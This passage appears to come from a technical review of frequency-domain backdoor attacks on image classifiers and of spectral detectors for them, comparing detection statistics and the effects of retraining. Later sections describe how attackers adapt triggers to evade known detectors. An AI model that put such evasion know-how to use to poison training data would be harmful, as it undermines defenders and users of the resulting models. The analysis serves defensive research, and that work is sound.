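All three positions are inside the region that both Qiao et al. and Liu et al. call low-frequency, if that region is a square. The example is therefore realistic for the lowest frequencies, but it understates how easy it would be to find a trigger near the outer corner. These figures also assume that the defender looks at one coefficient and knows which one. A detector could do better by combining all nine altered coefficients, but it would do worse if it had to find them first.

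### The slope of the spectrum

Liu and colleagues tentatively propose a statistic for finding poisoned pictures, in an appendix on defences against attacks like their own. It uses the fact that power in natural images falls steadily with frequency. For each picture, the method:

1. takes the DCT of each colour channel and squares the coefficients
2. groups the coefficients by their distance from the low-frequency corner
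3. averages each group, then averages the three channels
4. plots the logarithm of this average against the logarithm of the distance and fits a straight line.

The statistic is the slope of the line, and Liu and colleagues report its average and standard deviation over 1,000 random CIFAR-10 pictures. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming the slopes follow normal distributions. It gives the probability that a random triggered picture has a shallower slope than a random clean one, so 50% would be no better than guessing.

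| Pictures | Average slope | Standard deviation | Triggered slope is shallower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1.892 | 0.381 | – |
| LADDER | −1.824 | 0.380 | 55% |
| FTrojan | −1.824 | 0.359 | 55% |
| FIBA | −1.783 | 0.346 | 58% |
| Blend | −1.760 | 0.351 | 60% |
| BadNets | −1.688 | 0.380 | 65% |
| SIG | −1.592 | 0.365 | 72% |

The slope distributions of clean and LADDER pictures overlap almost completely, so Liu and colleagues' description of the slope as a feasible indicator of poisoned data seems too strong for single pictures. The slope is a weak indicator even for the BadNets patch, although Zeng and colleagues' original detector caught 90.5% of pictures with that patch. The slope reduces more than a thousand coefficients per channel to one number, which loses most of the evidence.

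The slope is more useful when averaged over a whole class. LADDER changes it by 0.18 standard deviations, close to the 0.2 in the invented example. If a third of a 7,500-picture class carried the trigger, the class's average slope would move by about 0.023, or five standard errors. A defender would have only ten averages to check instead of 30,720, so that shift would be very strong evidence.

The defender again needs a reliable clean value. They can't take one from the literature, since Mao and Li's exponent for the CIFAR-10 power spectrum was 2.70 and the clean slope here is −1.89. The gap presumably comes from different ways of fitting the line. Relabelled pictures of other objects could also move the average.

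FTrojan's spikes are obvious on an average map, unlike LADDER's changes, yet the average slopes of the two differ by only 0.0002. A trigger that is hard to see on an average map can therefore still fail another spectral test.

LADDER made the slope shallower, although extra power at the lowest frequencies should make it steeper. In a line fitted to distances from 1 to 31, extra power makes the slope shallower only beyond a distance of about 12, so LADDER's coefficients may lie mostly towards the outer part of its search region. Clipping may also have added some high-frequency energy.

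### Retraining a detector on smooth triggers

A trained detector can use far more of the spectrum than a slope captures. Zeng and colleagues built one for ordinary triggers, but it was weak against their smooth trigger. On German traffic signs, it caught 55.31% of images with the smooth trigger, compared with at least 92% for every earlier trigger.

When first tuned on pictures with a simple blurred pattern, the CIFAR-10 detector recognised that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed to detect other blurred patterns or the optimised smooth trigger. It had apparently learned nothing general about smooth triggers.

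They then tuned it on the optimised trigger instead, with one pass through 20,000 pictures, half clean and half triggered. The detector did much better, reaching 82.49% accuracy on the optimised trigger and catching an average of 89.37% of pictures with blurred patterns it hadn't seen. Tuning a detector on German signs gave similar results.

| | CIFAR-10 | German signs |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with no detector | 97.25% | 97.86% |
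| ASR with the original detector | not given | 40.97% |
| ASR with the tuned detector | 19.72% | 13.27% |
| ASR when the tuned detector also filters training data | 18.03% | 13.03% |

On German signs, tuning raised the share of triggered pictures caught from 55.31% to 85.53%. The paper gives F1 scores of 0.664 and 0.8628, from which we can work out the false-positive rates. (The F1 score combines the share of triggered pictures caught with the share of flagged pictures that really are triggered.) If half of the test pictures were clean, as in the earlier tests,

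$$F_1=\frac{2d}{1+d+\text{FPR}},\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{2d}{F_1}-1-d,$$

where $d$ is the share of triggered pictures caught. This gives about 11% before tuning and 13% after, so the tuned detector caught many more triggers with few extra false alarms.

Detecting the smooth trigger may have required flagging more clean pictures on CIFAR-10. An ASR of 19.72% suggests that the detector caught about 80% of triggered pictures, assuming that the missed ones fooled the classifier as often as usual. Combined with an accuracy of 82.49%, this gives a rough estimate of 15% for the false-positive rate, compared with 2.3% for the original detector.

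Also filtering the training data made little difference. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a filter that misses a fifth of the poisoned pictures would leave about 1,000 in CIFAR-10, which may be enough for a network to learn the backdoor. If the ASRs in the last row come from using both filters, the retrained network probably still had a working backdoor, and most of the protection came from rejecting pictures at the input.

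### Would retraining work on a new trigger?

Zeng and colleagues attribute the success on unseen patterns to the optimised trigger being the hardest case. They used the detector's outputs to choose a typical clean picture, then measured how far each kind of triggered picture was from it. Pictures with the optimised trigger were closer to the clean one than pictures with any of the blurred patterns were. A boundary that separates optimised-trigger pictures from clean ones should therefore also separate the easier cases.

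This is plausible, and in practice defenders could train on the hardest-to-detect smooth trigger they can make. But the defender in this experiment had the attacker's exact trigger. A real defender would have to generate a substitute and hope it resembled the real one.

The unseen patterns are a fairer test, but Zeng and colleagues themselves describe them as weak triggers. It would be more informative to tune the detector on one optimised trigger and test it on another, preferably one made by a different method. LFBA and LADDER would be good candidates because each changes only a few coefficients, and the resulting images may be closer to clean ones than any the detector was trained on.

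### A model detector with its scores reversed

Zeng and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Meta Neural Analysis, a defence that examines models instead of images. It trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored models to predict whether a new model has a backdoor. On models with the smooth trigger, its AUC was 0.0776.

AUC, also called AUROC, here measures how often the detector gives the backdoored model a more suspicious score than the clean model it is paired with. Random guessing would score about 0.5. An AUC of 0.0776 means the clean model got the more suspicious score in about 92 of every 100 pairs.

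So the detector responded to the backdoor, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its scores would give a very good AUC of 0.9224. But a defender couldn't know to reverse them without examples of smooth-trigger models, and doing so would probably ruin the detector's performance on ordinary triggers.

Adding models with smooth triggers to the training set raised the AUC to 0.694, which is better than chance, but detection accuracy was 42.85%, which would be worse than chance on a balanced test. These figures can both be right because AUC measures only how the scores rank the models, while accuracy also depends on where the defender sets the threshold. A badly placed threshold can produce low accuracy even when the ranking is moderately good.

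Zeng and colleagues call this a small case study and don't say how many models they tested. It supports their claim that defences improve when designers consider smooth triggers, but the improved defence was still far from reliable.

### Tests of newer triggers

Qiao et al. and Liu et al. both cite the detector from Zeng et al., but their evidence for spectral stealth is average and difference maps. Neither group reports how many of its triggered images a trained spectral detector would catch.

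In the closest recent test, a trained DCT detector almost never recognised 3S-Attack's trigger. That trigger isn't confined to low frequencies, so the result applies only indirectly to LFBA and LADDER. Yin and colleagues also didn't retrain the detector on 3S triggers, the step that improved detection for Zeng and colleagues.

The results on animal photographs are weak evidence that retraining might help. The detector flagged 0.98% of triggered pictures and no clean ones. If the test used most of the dataset's 2,500 test pictures, the detector flagged more than 20 triggered pictures, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. A 1% detection rate is useless in itself, but it suggests that some triggered pictures contain a trace the detector can detect.

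### Attacks designed around a known detector

Attackers can also adapt to frequency detectors. *Narcissus* (2022) presents an attack that adds optimised noise to correctly labelled images. The first version of the noise had strong high-frequency artifacts, so a frequency detector found it easily. Restricting the search to low-frequency patterns made the trigger about as stealthy in the spectrum as Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger. With 0.8% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and all labels correct, the adapted trigger's ASR was 77.59% higher than the smooth trigger's.

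This shows that avoiding a known detector can be fairly simple, and that the attack can still work. But matching the smooth trigger's stealth is a limited achievement, since a retrained detector caught most pictures with that trigger. Retraining might work just as well against the adapted noise.

*Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* goes further and uses a detector to train the trigger. If $p_i$ is the probability that the detector assigns to picture $i$ being poisoned, the trigger generator minimises

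$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log(1-p_i)$$

together with the squared pixel changes. The first term is small when the detector considers every poisoned picture clean. The generator also smooths its output to remove high frequencies.

The detector in this experiment was weak. It caught 87% of pictures with the BadNets patch and 56% with Blend, but only 3% with the $\ell_0$ trigger. It averaged 32% over seven earlier triggers, while Zeng and colleagues' original detector averaged 98.5% on much the same triggers, though on different pictures. The paper doesn't give the detector's result on the trigger trained to fool it, and the evidence of stealth is again a picture of a smooth spectrum.

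The detector's weights stayed fixed while the generator trained. A defender could use a different network, or retrain the same one on examples from the generator, and might then detect the trigger. An attacker who supplies training data must also choose a trigger before releasing the data, while the defender can scan it later with newer detectors. According to the paper, defenders could find its invisible triggers by looking for abnormal values in the frequency domain.
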